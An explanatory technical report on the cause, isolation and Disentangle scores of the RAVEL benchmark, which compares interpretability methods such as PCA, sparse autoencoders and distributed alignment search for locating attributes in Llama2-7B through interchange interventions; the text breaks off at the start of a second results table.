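# Cause and isolation scores for methods that locate attributes inside language models

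## What do the cause and isolation scores measure?

The cause score and the isolation score measure how well a method has located one piece of information inside a language model. Suppose a researcher suspects that some part of the model's internal computation represents which country a city is in. The researcher copies that part from a run on one city into a run on another and looks at the output. The cause score is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the first city's country. The isolation score is the share after which the model's answers about other attributes, such as the local language, don't change. Interpretability researchers have several methods for choosing which part to swap, and these methods rank differently on the two scores.

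Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced both scores in *RAVEL*, along with a benchmark of the same name, which stands for Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models.

### Hidden states, neurons and features

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Huang and colleagues ran their tests on Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta whose hidden states each have 4,096 numbers. What the model outputs about Paris depends on these vectors.

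A single dimension of the vector, here called a neuron, is the simplest place to look for an attribute, but a neuron rarely represents only one concept. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for giving each concept its own dimension, and a model that handles all kinds of text has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A concept can therefore lie along a direction that combines many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many such directions. Researchers call neurons that represent several concepts polysemantic.

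An invented model whose hidden state has two numbers, one per neuron, shows why it is difficult to change one attribute without changing another. Half the sum of the numbers codes the continent, and half their difference (the first minus the second) codes the language. Paris has the state (3, 1), so its continent value is 2 and its language value is 1. Tokyo has the state (1, 7), which gives 4 and −3. Copying Tokyo's first neuron into Paris produces the state (1, 1), with a continent value of 1 and a language value of 0. Both values have changed, and neither matches Tokyo's. Copying Tokyo's half-sum instead, while keeping Paris's half-difference, produces the state (5, 3). Both neurons have changed, but the continent value is now Tokyo's 4 and the language value is still Paris's 1.

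The conversion in that example is a featurizer, a function that maps a hidden state to new coordinates and back. A feature is the set of new coordinates that a method assigns to one attribute, which in the example is the half-sum. Real featurizers include rotations of the 4,096-dimensional space and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a hidden state as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Methods differ in how they find the featurizer and the feature, but RAVEL applies the same test to all of them.

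### Why swap a value instead of reading it?

One could also train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict the continent from the hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information about the continent. The model may not use that information, though, because a probe can exploit any regularity in the hidden state, including one that no later layer uses.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, high probe accuracy was a poor guide to what happened when they changed the model's internal state. At layer 7 of Llama2-7B, a linear probe predicted the biological category of a physical object (plant, animal and so on) with 90% accuracy for objects absent from the probe's training data. They also used an adversarial probe to find the subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from reading the attribute. When they swapped that subspace between objects, the model gave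 the other object's category in only 30.6% of cases. Distributed alignment search, which learns its subspace from the effects of swaps, reached 52.0% at the same layer and token, so some usable form of the category passes through this point in the network. The comparison between the two methods is rough because their subspaces may differ in size.

The swap itself has a name, the interchange intervention. It needs a base input $x$, the prompt whose output the researcher observes, and a source input $x'$, the prompt that supplies the new value. Huang and colleagues write it as

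$$\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x, x') = \tau\Big(\mathcal{M}_{F \leftarrow \mathrm{GetFeature}(\mathcal{M}(x'),\,F)}(x)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $F$ is the feature, and $\mathrm{GetFeature}(\mathcal{M}(x'), F)$ is the feature's value when the model processes the source input $x'$. The subscript with the arrow means the model runs on the base input $x$ with the feature held at that value, and $\tau$ picks out the token the model then predicts. In practice, the researcher computes the hidden state on both inputs, applies the featurizer to each, overwrites the feature's coordinates in the base with those from the source, converts the result back to a hidden state, and runs the remaining layers. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory of this operation for any invertible change of coordinates.

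When the feature is a linear subspace the procedure collapses to one line. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the hidden states on the base and the source, and let the rows of $W$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. The new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W^{\top}W\,(h' - h)$$

so the part of the difference that lies in the subspace crosses over and the rest of $h$ stays put.

An interchange intervention takes the feature's value from a second input, so the value is one the model really computed. Most arbitrary values never occur when the model processes text, and we learn little about its normal operation from how it behaves when a feature is set to one of them. Even with a value from a real input, though, the recombined state, such as Paris with Tokyo's continent, may be one that no real prompt produces.

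### The RAVEL data

RAVEL covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. For example, the record for Paris lists Europe, France, French, latitude 49, longitude 2 and the timezone Europe/Paris. In the table below, the value before each arrow is for the full dataset, and the value after it is for the part that Huang and colleagues kept for Llama2-7B. The last column gives the model's average accuracy on the prompts they kept.

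| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, timezone | 3,552 → 800 | 150 → 90 | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 → 600 | 100 → 60 | 94.3% |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 → 600 | 60 → 40 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | biological category, color, size, texture | 563 → 400 | 60 → 40 | 94.3% |
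| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 → 400 | 50 → 30 | 96.4% |

The attributes within each entity type are chosen to test a method on several kinds of entanglement. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its timezone makes its country easy to guess but doesn't strictly imply it. Latitude and longitude are much less correlated, but their answers come from the same pool of numbers.

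The prompts come in two forms. An attribute prompt mentions the entity and stops just before the attribute's value, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some attribute prompts are plain sentences and others are fragments of JSON, a data format in which such facts often appear on the web. Some also begin with worked examples. An entity prompt mentions the entity without querying any attribute. Huang and colleagues sampled the entity prompts from Wikipedia, and these can serve only as source inputs because they have no right answer to check.

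Filtering reduced the 3,552 cities to 800. For each entity type, the authors kept the entities on which Llama2-7B was most accurate across all templates, and the templates on which it was most accurate across all entities. They were lenient about what counted as correct: they allowed two degrees either way for latitude and longitude, accepted variant transcriptions for pronunciation, and checked open-ended answers, such as the duties of an occupation, by hand. They filtered because a failed swap is not evidence about the feature if the model already can't place the city in the right country. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, filter their inputs in the same way, to separate failures of the interpretation from ordinary failures at the task. As a result, the scores describe the model on the facts it retrieves most reliably, and it could organize the facts it retrieves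 less reliably in a different way.

A method must also generalize beyond the examples it learned from, and RAVEL tests this in two settings. The Entity setting uses half the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test, with the same templates throughout. The Context setting splits each attribute's templates in those proportions and keeps the entities the same. High scores are easier to get in the Context setting, at least for probes. When familiar entities appeared in new templates, the linear probes at layer 7 read almost every attribute with 100% accuracy, including the pronunciation of verbs. On unfamiliar verbs, their accuracy for pronunciation was zero. This contrast is extreme because each verb has its own pronunciation, so the classifier has no label for a verb that wasn't in its training data. But it shows that in the Context setting a method can learn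 to recognize the individual entity and look up the answer.

### Paris and Tokyo

To test a candidate feature for the continent, a researcher could use, for example, the base input "Paris is in the continent of" and the source input "Tokyo is a large city." The model normally continues the base input with "Europe". The researcher runs the model on the source input and records the feature's value at the last token of "Tokyo", then runs the model on the base input with the feature at the last token of "Paris" set to the recorded value. If the output is now "Asia", the feature passes the cause test on this pair.

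The researcher then keeps the feature and the source and changes the base to "People in Paris speak". The right output is now "French", the same as without the swap. If the model outputs "Japanese" instead, the supposed continent feature also carries information about language.

The source sentence in this pair has nothing to do with continents. Whatever crossed over is therefore unlikely to be a half-prepared answer to a question about continents, and more likely to be something the model computes about Tokyo whenever the name turns up. (Attribute prompts can also serve as sources in RAVEL, so not every pair has this advantage.)

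Both tests rest on a hypothesis about how the model answers, which *MIB* (2025), a later interpretability benchmark that reuses the city data, writes as a causal model. Given a city, the network fills in one variable each for continent, country and language, and a final variable then selects the one that the prompt is about. If the network works like this, changing the continent variable must change the answer when the prompt is about the continent and have no effect when the prompt is about the language. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a parallel example with Nobel laureates. The base is a prompt about Albert Einstein's field of study, and the source is a sentence that mentions Marie Curie. The correct output is "chemistry" after a swap of the field feature and "physics" after a swap of the birth-year feature.

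### The formulas

Write $A_E$ for the value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$, so that the continent of Paris is $A_E$ and the continent of Tokyo is $A_{E'}$. The cause score of a feature $F$ for attribute $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x, x') = A_{E'}\,\big]$$

where $x$ runs over prompts about attribute $A$ of the base entity and $x'$ over prompts that mention the source entity. The expectation of a true-or-false statement is just the share of cases in which it is true. For an entity type with $k$ attributes, the isolation score is

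$$\mathrm{Iso}(A, F) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^{*}\neq A}\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x^{*}, x') = A^{*}_{E}\,\big]$$

where $x^{*}$ is a prompt about one of the other attributes, $A^{*}$, and the correct answer is the base entity's own value. The Disentangle score is their plain average:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A, F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) + \mathrm{Iso}(A, F)\big]$$

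Huang and colleagues average this over the attributes of an entity type, and then over the five types, to get one figure per method. Their choice of equal weighting has some influence on which method scores highest.

In one reported result, the feature that distributed alignment search found for a city's country scored 83.8% on cause and 30.1% on isolation for unfamiliar cities, giving a Disentangle score of 57.0%. Swapping the feature changed the model's answer about the country as intended roughly five times in six, but it also changed the answers about the other attributes roughly seven times in ten.

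The isolation score counts any output other than the base entity's value as a failure. If "People in Paris speak" yields "Japanese", the feature also carries language. If it yields gibberish, the swap has damaged the hidden state. The score treats both the same. Similarly, the cause score counts a swap as a failure whether the output stays "Europe" or changes to a wrong continent such as "Africa". Because isolation is an average over the other attributes, it can also hide a failure concentrated in one of them. A country feature that always changes the continent too, but leaves the other four city attributes untouched, still gets 80%.

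A cause score can also be low because of where the intervention is made. Huang and colleagues intervene only at the last token of the entity's name, one layer at a time. If the model also uses the attribute from an earlier token of the name, even a good feature at the last token will have a weak effect. They describe the restriction as a simplification for their baselines and expect the best methods to use other tokens as well.

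### Do the two entities in a cause test always differ?

The cause score makes sense only if the base and the source have different values for the attribute. If the continent is swapped from Seoul into Tokyo, the correct answer is "Asia" whether or not the feature works. The formula doesn't exclude such pairs, and the README of the benchmark's code, available in Ecosyste.ms' *RAVEL* listing, gives no rule for them. According to the README, each test record contains a base input, a source input, the answer if the swap should have an effect, and the answer if it should have none. In the sample record, the base is about Tokyo's country, the source mentions Vancouver, and the two answers are Canada and Japan.

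The published scores allow an indirect check. If the pairs were random and an attribute had $m$ possible values with frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_m$, two entities would share a value with probability $p_1^2 + \dots + p_m^2$, which is at least $1/m$. An intervention that changed nothing would get a cause score equal to this probability. The size of a physical object has four values in RAVEL (mm, cm, m, km), so the score would be at least 25%. Texture has two values (hard and soft), so the score would be at least 50%.

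Some of the features in Huang and colleagues' results change almost nothing when swapped. For size, the neurons selected by binary masking, a method that learns which existing dimensions to swap, had an isolation score of 98.0% and a cause score of 2.0%. For texture, a sparse autoencoder scored 95.3% on isolation and 29.0% on cause, and binary masking scored 97.7% and 30.0%. These cause scores are far below the free shares. Random pairs could produce them only if the swaps regularly spoiled the answer about size even between two objects of the same size, while leaving nearly every other answer intact, which is hard to believe. So the great majority of the cause pairs in the published results almost certainly differ in value.

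Anyone who builds new pairs from the data has to take the same precaution, because pairs with equal values inflate the cause score. If a share $q$ of the pairs have equal values, and swaps between them leave the right answer in place, then a reported cause score $C$ corresponds to a true success rate of $(C - q)/(1 - q)$ on the other pairs. With $q$ at 25%, a reported 60% corresponds to a true rate of 47%. The inflation is worst for attributes with few values, so continent (six values in RAVEL) would look easier to locate than country (158) for reasons unrelated to the model.

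Equal values also inflate the isolation score, in this case by hiding leakage. The city list on Hugging Face gives French as the language of Abidjan, in Ivory Coast. If one copied the entire hidden state from Abidjan into Paris, language included, "People in Paris speak" should still yield "French". Each test record in the README holds both answers, so dropping records whose two answers are identical would protect both scores. The published isolation scores don't show whether this was done, because damage to the hidden state also lowers them and could mask the inflation.

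### Can a feature score perfectly on both?

Huang and colleagues say it may not be possible for a feature to reach 100% on both the cause and isolation scores. Two attributes may be inseparable in the model itself, in which case even a better method would not find such a feature.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, describes the goal for a country feature as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language. *MIB* adds that the continent has to stay the same, so the model must place Paris in Japan and also in Europe. A network that stored the three facts separately could do this, but one that retrieved the country first and worked out the continent from it could not, because changing the country would also change the continent. The feature would then be the right one, and its failure on the isolation test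 would accurately reflect how the network computes. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which still used the benchmark in November 2026, keeps the strict requirement that an intervention on an attribute the prompt is not about should change nothing.

The results offer some support for the warning. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, even though the methods have different training objectives. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the model, though it could also come from something the methods have in common, such as their restriction to one token and to linear features.

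A poor Disentangle score can therefore mean either that the method is bad or that the model itself entangles the attributes. To address this, Huang and colleagues compare methods on the same model. If two methods are both faithful to the network, the one that separates the attributes better has come closer to whatever separation exists there, so it can be ranked higher. The comparison doesn't show how close to 100% the best possible method could get.

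## How does each method decide what to swap?

Every method that RAVEL tests needs a set of coordinates for the hidden state and a way to select the ones that belong to the attribute. In the two-neuron example, the coordinates were the half-sum and the half-difference, and the half-sum was selected for the continent. Selection can affect a method's score as much as the coordinates do, and Huang and colleagues did not select in the same way for every method, so a result such as "sparse autoencoders do worse than neurons" may not be due to the coordinates alone.

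### Full replacement and principal components

Full replacement, the baseline, copies all 4,096 numbers from the source's token into the base's token, whichever attribute the test is about. This transfers both the source's country and its language, along with traces of the words before the name in the source prompt. The isolation test should therefore fail on most pairs of entities that differ.

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes hidden states in new coordinates. It finds the direction along which a large collection of hidden states varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most, and so on until it has 4,096 directions. Huang and colleagues rescaled every neuron to mean zero and variance one, then ran PCA on hidden states from the training prompts for each entity type.

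This procedure doesn't identify which components relate to continents. To find them, the method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute's value from the components, with an L1 penalty, which adds a term to the training loss proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, as scikit-learn's *Feature selection* explains. The components whose weight exceeds a small threshold become the feature.

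The swap then works as for any linear subspace, apart from the rescaling. If the columns of $P_S$ are the selected components and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' standard deviations, the new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + D\,P_S P_S^{\top} D^{-1}(h' - h)$$

and with no components selected, $h$ comes back exactly as it was.

The strength of the penalty controls how many components are kept. At all four strengths tested, the selected components overlapped heavily with the ones of greatest variance, and for most attributes the largest feature got the best Disentangle score, so the classifier seems to have singled out very little. This isn't surprising, because a direction along which cities differ a lot probably reflects several of their attributes at once.

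### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a hidden state:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1(h - b_2) + b_1\big), \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In RAVEL the list $f$ has 16,384 entries, four for every neuron. (The literature calls these entries features too, but here a feature is still a whole set of them.) Training minimizes

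$$\sum \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2 + \lVert f\rVert_1$$

where the first term rewards an accurate copy and the second keeps most entries at zero.

Huang and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each entity type, on hidden states from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that each mention an entity from the training set. These autoencoders are rather specialized, since public ones are usually trained on huge amounts of general text. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested four public autoencoders on RAVEL's city data, using a much smaller OpenAI model from 2019.

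As with PCA, an L1-penalized classifier predicts the attribute from the entries, and the entries with enough weight form the feature. The best penalty strength varied by attribute. The swap differs from PCA's because most entries are zero on both inputs. In the autoencoders that Chaudhary and Geiger tested, between 95% and 98% of the entries were inactive. Swapping therefore mostly means switching off the few selected entries that the base input activated and switching on the few that the source input activated.

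### What the autoencoder loses

The autoencoder is the only method that alters the base's hidden state even when a researcher swaps nothing, because its reconstruction $\hat h$ is never quite equal to $h$. The model continues from this altered state and may answer differently. Huang and colleagues point out that the featurizer is truly invertible only if the reconstruction loss is zero, and that a larger loss makes the method less faithful to the model.

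Chaudhary and Geiger measured the damage directly. They kept 40 cities that have one-token names and whose country and continent GPT-2 small gave correctly after five worked examples. They then replaced the hidden state at the city's name with its reconstruction, without swapping anything, and counted how many answers stayed correct. The table gives the percentage for each autoencoder, with the prompts for their country swaps before the slash and the prompts for their continent swaps after it.

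| Autoencoder | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95 / 95 | 88 / 90 |
| Joseph Bloom | 56 / 47 | 77 / 86 |
| Apollo, trained also to preserve the model's output | 67 / 35 | 83 / 61 |
| Apollo, trained also to preserve output and later layers | 1 / 0 | 84 / 76 |

The size of an autoencoder's reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much knowledge it destroys. At layer 5, on the country prompts, the last autoencoder in the table had about two and a half times the squared error of Bloom's but kept more of the answers, possibly because it was trained to preserve what the rest of the model computes. Chaudhary and Geiger call this only weak evidence.

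The 1% at layer 1 is hard to believe, because swapping the country through the same autoencoder made the model give the source city's country 86% of the time. A decoder that removes nearly all knowledge of cities could not also transfer the right country from another city, so either one of the figures is wrong or the reconstruction was handled differently in the two measurements.

One can avoid the damage by adding the lost part back. *MIB* does this in all its SAE interventions: after the swap and the decoding, it adds the base input's own error, $h - \hat h$. Because the decoder is linear, the result simplifies to

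$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_{i \in S}(f'_i - f_i)\,d_i$$

where $S$ is the set of selected entries, $f_i$ and $f'_i$ are an entry's values on the base and the source, and $d_i$ is the direction that the decoder assigns to it (a column of $W_2$). With nothing selected, the state doesn't change.

RAVEL appears to leave out the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The paper defines the mapping back to the hidden state as the decoder alone. The code's README, written by Huang and colleagues, has a template for new methods that encodes both inputs, overwrites the chosen coordinates and decodes the result, with no step to restore what was lost. explanare (2024), the GitHub account that hosts RAVEL's code, also added an autoencoder intervention to pyvene, the library behind the experiments, and described it as a swap in the autoencoder's latent space, without mentioning an error term. RAVEL's SAE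 scores therefore almost certainly reflect some damage unrelated to which entries the classifier selected.

The isolation scores show that the SAE's lossy reconstruction did little damage for cities. Swapping the SAE's longitude feature left 93.3% of the answers about other attributes correct for unfamiliar cities. Every answer had gone through the same reconstruction, so reconstruction alone can have spoiled at most about 7% of them. The limits are similar for verbs and physical objects, but much looser for Nobel laureates and occupations, where the SAE's best isolation scores were 80.1% and 68.9%.

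*MIB*'s convention seems better for judging a feature, since an intervention that swaps nothing should have no effect. However, a swap leaves the error in place, and the error contains whatever the dictionary failed to capture about the base entity, possibly including some information about its continent. If later layers can still recover "Europe" from the error, the cause score drops.

### The adversarial probe

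The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) looks for a subspace whose removal makes the attribute unreadable. The rows of $W$ again span the subspace, and there are $r$ of them. Removing the subspace from the hidden state leaves $(I - W^{\top}W)h$, and a linear classifier $\theta$ predicts the attribute from what is left. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{W}\sum_{x}\mathrm{CE}\big(\theta^{\top}(I - W^{\top}W)\,h_x,\; A_{E_x}\big)$$

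where $h_x$ is the hidden state on prompt $x$, $A_{E_x}$ is the correct value for the entity in that prompt, and $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct value. Training adjusts the classifier to lower this loss and the subspace to raise it. The subspace that results becomes the feature. Where an attribute has a very large number of possible values, as longitude does, Huang and colleagues used only the first token of the value as the label.

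They tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions. For attributes that a linear classifier predicts well, the best size was usually 32 or 128, so these subspaces can be fairly small. But the loss depends only on the target attribute. If a direction encodes both continent and language, removing it prevents the classifier from detecting the continent but also removes language information, which the loss doesn't penalize.

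### Learning from the swaps

Binary masking (DBM) and distributed alignment search (DAS) learn what to swap without a classifier. During training, both perform swaps, compare the model's output with the output a successful swap would produce, and adjust the feature to reduce the difference. The language model's weights stay fixed.

Binary masking keeps the neurons as coordinates and learns one number $m_i$ for each. During training the hidden state is a blend of base and source,

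$$h_{\text{new}} = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big)\circ h + \sigma(m/T)\circ h'$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies the vectors neuron by neuron. At a high temperature $T$ each neuron can take a mixture of the two values. Huang and colleagues lowered $T$ from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$ as training went on, which turns the sigmoid into something close to a switch: the neuron comes from the source or stays with the base. The loss is

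$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\text{output after the swap},\, A_{E'}\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to give the source entity's value. The second keeps the feature small, and a $\lambda$ of around 0.001 worked best.

That penalty acts on $m_i$ itself, as it also does in the tutorial code of Stanford NLP's *IOI with Masked Interventions*, so it pulls $m_i$ towards zero. At zero the sigmoid equals one half, which blends base and source evenly, whereas keeping a neuron at its base value requires a clearly negative $m_i$. RAVEL's final threshold excludes half-blended neurons from the feature, so the penalty still makes features smaller. But a mask's performance in training can depend on blends that the threshold removes in the test.

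Distributed alignment search learns the coordinates as well. Geiger, Wu and Potts (2024), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it to replace brute-force search with gradient descent, and to let one neuron play several roles at once. In its original form the method learns a full rotation of the hidden state and takes the first $r$ rotated coordinates as the feature. Learning all 4,096 directions is expensive, so Huang and colleagues learned only the $r$ that they swap, which are the rows of $W$ in the earlier formula for swapping a subspace. The loss is the cross-entropy on the source entity's value,

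$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x, x'),\, A_{E'}\big)$$

and gradient descent turns the directions in $W$ until swaps along them produce that value. There is no separate selection step. For most attributes the best $r$ was large, 512 or 2,048, and the latter is half the hidden state.

A finished mask is a special case of such a subspace. If every row of $W$ contained a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the subspace swap would copy $r$ whole neurons and leave the rest unchanged. DAS can therefore represent any feature that DBM finds at the same size, so when DAS does worse than a mask of that size, the cause must be the loss or the training.

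### Adding a loss for isolation

Neither DBM's cause loss nor DAS's measures whether the other attributes change. Copying everything about the city would minimize either loss, as long as the model then named the right continent. DBM's size penalty indirectly gives the other attributes some protection, because swapping fewer neurons usually disturbs them less. DAS's only protection is the cap on its dimensions.

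The multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, add the missing demand. For each other attribute $A^{*}$, training also runs the swaps of the isolation test:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^{*}) = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(\mathcal{M}, F, x^{*}, x'),\, A^{*}_{E}\big)$$

For an entity type with $k$ attributes, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Disentangle}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} + \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^{*}\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^{*})$$

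MDBM generally did better with no size penalty, since a neuron that carries other attributes now raises the loss even without one. MDAS got high Disentangle scores with features that used only about 4% of the dimensions.

The weights in this sum match those of the Disentangle score, so MDBM and MDAS train on a smooth proxy for the score used to rank them. They still have to generalize, since the test uses entities or templates that weren't in training. But they very likely have an advantage on that score over methods whose training doesn't involve it.

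### Coordinates or selection?

PCA and the sparse autoencoder get their coordinates from hidden states alone, and Huang and colleagues list the supervision for both as "None". But the classifier that selects the features is trained on attribute labels, just as the adversarial probe is. It isn't trained on intervention labels, which give the answer the model should produce after a swap. The mask applied to the neurons is trained on those labels. The gap in RAVEL between neurons and SAE entries therefore combines differences in coordinates and selection, and we can't separate the two from the scores alone.

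The two methods could easily select very different entries. For example, Tokyo might activate one dictionary entry for Asian places and another for Japanese things, and later layers might use both to determine the continent. A classifier can predict "Asia" from the first entry alone, and the L1 penalty discourages any weight on the second. Swapping only the first entry into Paris then leaves Paris's counterpart to the second active, so the model gets mixed evidence about where the city is. A mask trained on swaps would do better here, because the loss stays high until everything that affects the answer has been swapped. The classifier can also give weight to an entry that predicts the continent well but has no effect on the answer.

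To compare coordinates fairly, one can use the same selection procedure for all of them. Chaudhary and Geiger learned a mask from interventions for both neurons and SAE entries, and *MIB* extends this to principal components. Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.interventions* already separates the choice of coordinates from the selection procedure, listing a mask over the original neurons and a mask over rotated coordinates as separate operations. With the same selection procedure, the methods differ mostly in their coordinates and, for an SAE, in the reconstruction error if nobody adds it back.

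DAS fits this scheme less neatly because it learns its coordinates from interventions. If it beats masked principal components, the reason could be that it finds a better kind of direction or simply that it learned its directions from intervention labels.

The names DBM and DAS refer to different methods in different benchmarks. Chaudhary and Geiger trained their masks on prompts about both attributes, so a country feature had to change the country and leave the continent unchanged. *MIB* takes its training labels from a causal model with the same two requirements. Their DBM and DAS are therefore closer to RAVEL's MDBM and MDAS.

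A learned mask can also select a large part of the hidden state. At layer 1 of GPT-2 small, Chaudhary and Geiger's mask swapped 89% of the neurons for the country and 12% for the continent. Their DAS features used 76% of the dimensions for the country and 21% for the continent. Their loss did not penalize size, and they had only two attributes to separate, so anything unrelated to both could be assigned to either one without increasing the loss.

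In RAVEL, interventions also slightly influenced the methods that weren't trained on them, because Huang and colleagues chose the settings for every method that gave the best Disentangle score on a set of tuning examples. They tuned the strength of the classifier's penalty for PCA and the SAE, and the number of dimensions for RLAP. Choosing among a few values gives a method far less information than training on thousands of swaps, so the table below, which covers the methods as RAVEL uses them, leaves this tuning out.

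| Method | Coordinates | How it selects | Supervision | Training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | neurons | takes all of them | none | neither |
| PCA | principal components | L1-penalized classifier | attribute labels, for selection only | neither |
| SAE | 16,384 dictionary entries | L1-penalized classifier | attribute labels, for selection only | neither |
| RLAP | learned directions | subspace whose removal defeats a classifier | attribute labels | neither |
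| DBM | neurons | learned mask | intervention labels | cause, with a penalty on size |
| DAS | learned directions | takes the whole learned subspace | intervention labels | cause |
| MDBM | neurons | learned mask | intervention labels | both |
| MDAS | learned directions | takes the whole learned subspace | intervention labels | both |

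## How does the order of the methods change with the score?

PCA had the highest cause score of the seven methods in RAVEL's published breakdown, and the lowest isolation score. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest cause score and the second-highest isolation score. Multi-task DAS, which had the highest Disentangle score, came first on isolation but sixth on cause. These results are from 2024 and cover only one model, Llama2-7B.

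Huang and colleagues rank the methods by the Disentangle score. They also give cause and isolation scores for each attribute and averages for each entity type, but no averages over all five types. Those averages were calculated for this report from their figures, with each type weighted equally, as in the Disentangle score. The tables below list cause before isolation, the reverse of the original order. They omit full replacement because the original breakdown has no row for it. The first table covers the Entity setting, where the test entities are absent from the training data.

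| Method | Cause (%) | Isolation (%) | Disentangle (%) | Cause rank | Isolation rank | Disentangle rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| MDBM | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| DBM | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| RLAP | 38.3 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| MDAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| SAE | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

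Swapping a PCA feature changed the target attribute to the source entity's value in just over half of the cases, but left only about a quarter of the answers about other attributes unchanged. Swapping an MDAS feature left nearly nine in ten of those answers unchanged, but changed the target attribute to the source's value in only about a third of cases.

Huang and colleagues conclude that more supervision gives better performance. That is roughly true of the Disentangle column but not of the cause column, where PCA, one of the least supervised methods, is first and MDAS, the most heavily supervised, is second from last. A reader who only wanted the method that most often changes the target attribute would make nearly opposite choices depending on which column they used.

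The Disentangle order is closer to the isolation order than to the cause order, even though the formula gives the two scores equal weight. The reason is how far apart the methods are. Their isolation averages span 62 points and their cause averages only 24, so a plain average mostly reflects differences in isolation. (Other weights can produce another winner.)

Looking at the two scores separately also changes the picture of what adding an isolation loss does. Going from DAS to MDAS raised the Disentangle score by only 3.6 points, because isolation rose by 22.6 points while cause fell by 15.3. Adding the isolation loss to binary masking raised cause by 3.4 points and left isolation almost unchanged, even though the loss rewards isolation. These binary masking averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On verbs, isolation rose from 15.7% to 45.1% and cause fell from 71.2% to 49.1%.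 On physical objects, isolation fell from 81.9% to 67.3% and cause rose from 26.9% to 46.1%.

### Counting the reversals

Kendall's tau puts a number on how far two rankings agree. One takes every pair of methods and checks whether the two scores put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order on both scores and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

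Two identical rankings give 1, a ranking and its exact reverse give −1, and a value of 0 means that agreements and reversals balance.

Seven methods make 21 pairs. In the Entity setting, 15 of these pairs reverse order between the cause and isolation scores and six keep the same order, so $\tau = (6 - 15)/21 \approx -0.43$. In those six pairs, on both scores, DAS is ahead of MDBM, DBM and the adversarial probe, MDBM and DBM are each ahead of the adversarial probe, and MDAS is ahead of the sparse autoencoder.

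With only seven methods, a tau of −0.43 is modest evidence of a general tendency. If the two orders were unrelated, 15 or more reversals would occur about one time in eight. Fourteen of the 15 reversals involve PCA, MDAS or the sparse autoencoder. PCA accounts for six because it is first on one score and last on the other. MDAS and the sparse autoencoder each switch order with DAS, MDBM, DBM and the adversarial probe, which adds eight. The remaining reversal is between DBM and MDBM, whose isolation averages differ by 0.3 points.

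So the table does not show a steady trade-off between the two scores across methods in general. Among the five methods with supervised features (the adversarial probe, DBM, DAS, MDBM and MDAS), five pairs have the same order on both scores and five have opposite orders, so tau is zero. A few methods do sit at the extremes, with PCA at the cause end and MDAS and the sparse autoencoder at the isolation end. MDAS does better than the sparse autoencoder on both scores.

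### Familiar entities in new prompts

In the Context setting, the training data includes the test entities but not the test prompt templates. The same calculation gives a somewhat different order there.

| Method | Cause (%) | Isolation (%) | Disentangle (%) | Cause rank | Isolation rank | Disentangle rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
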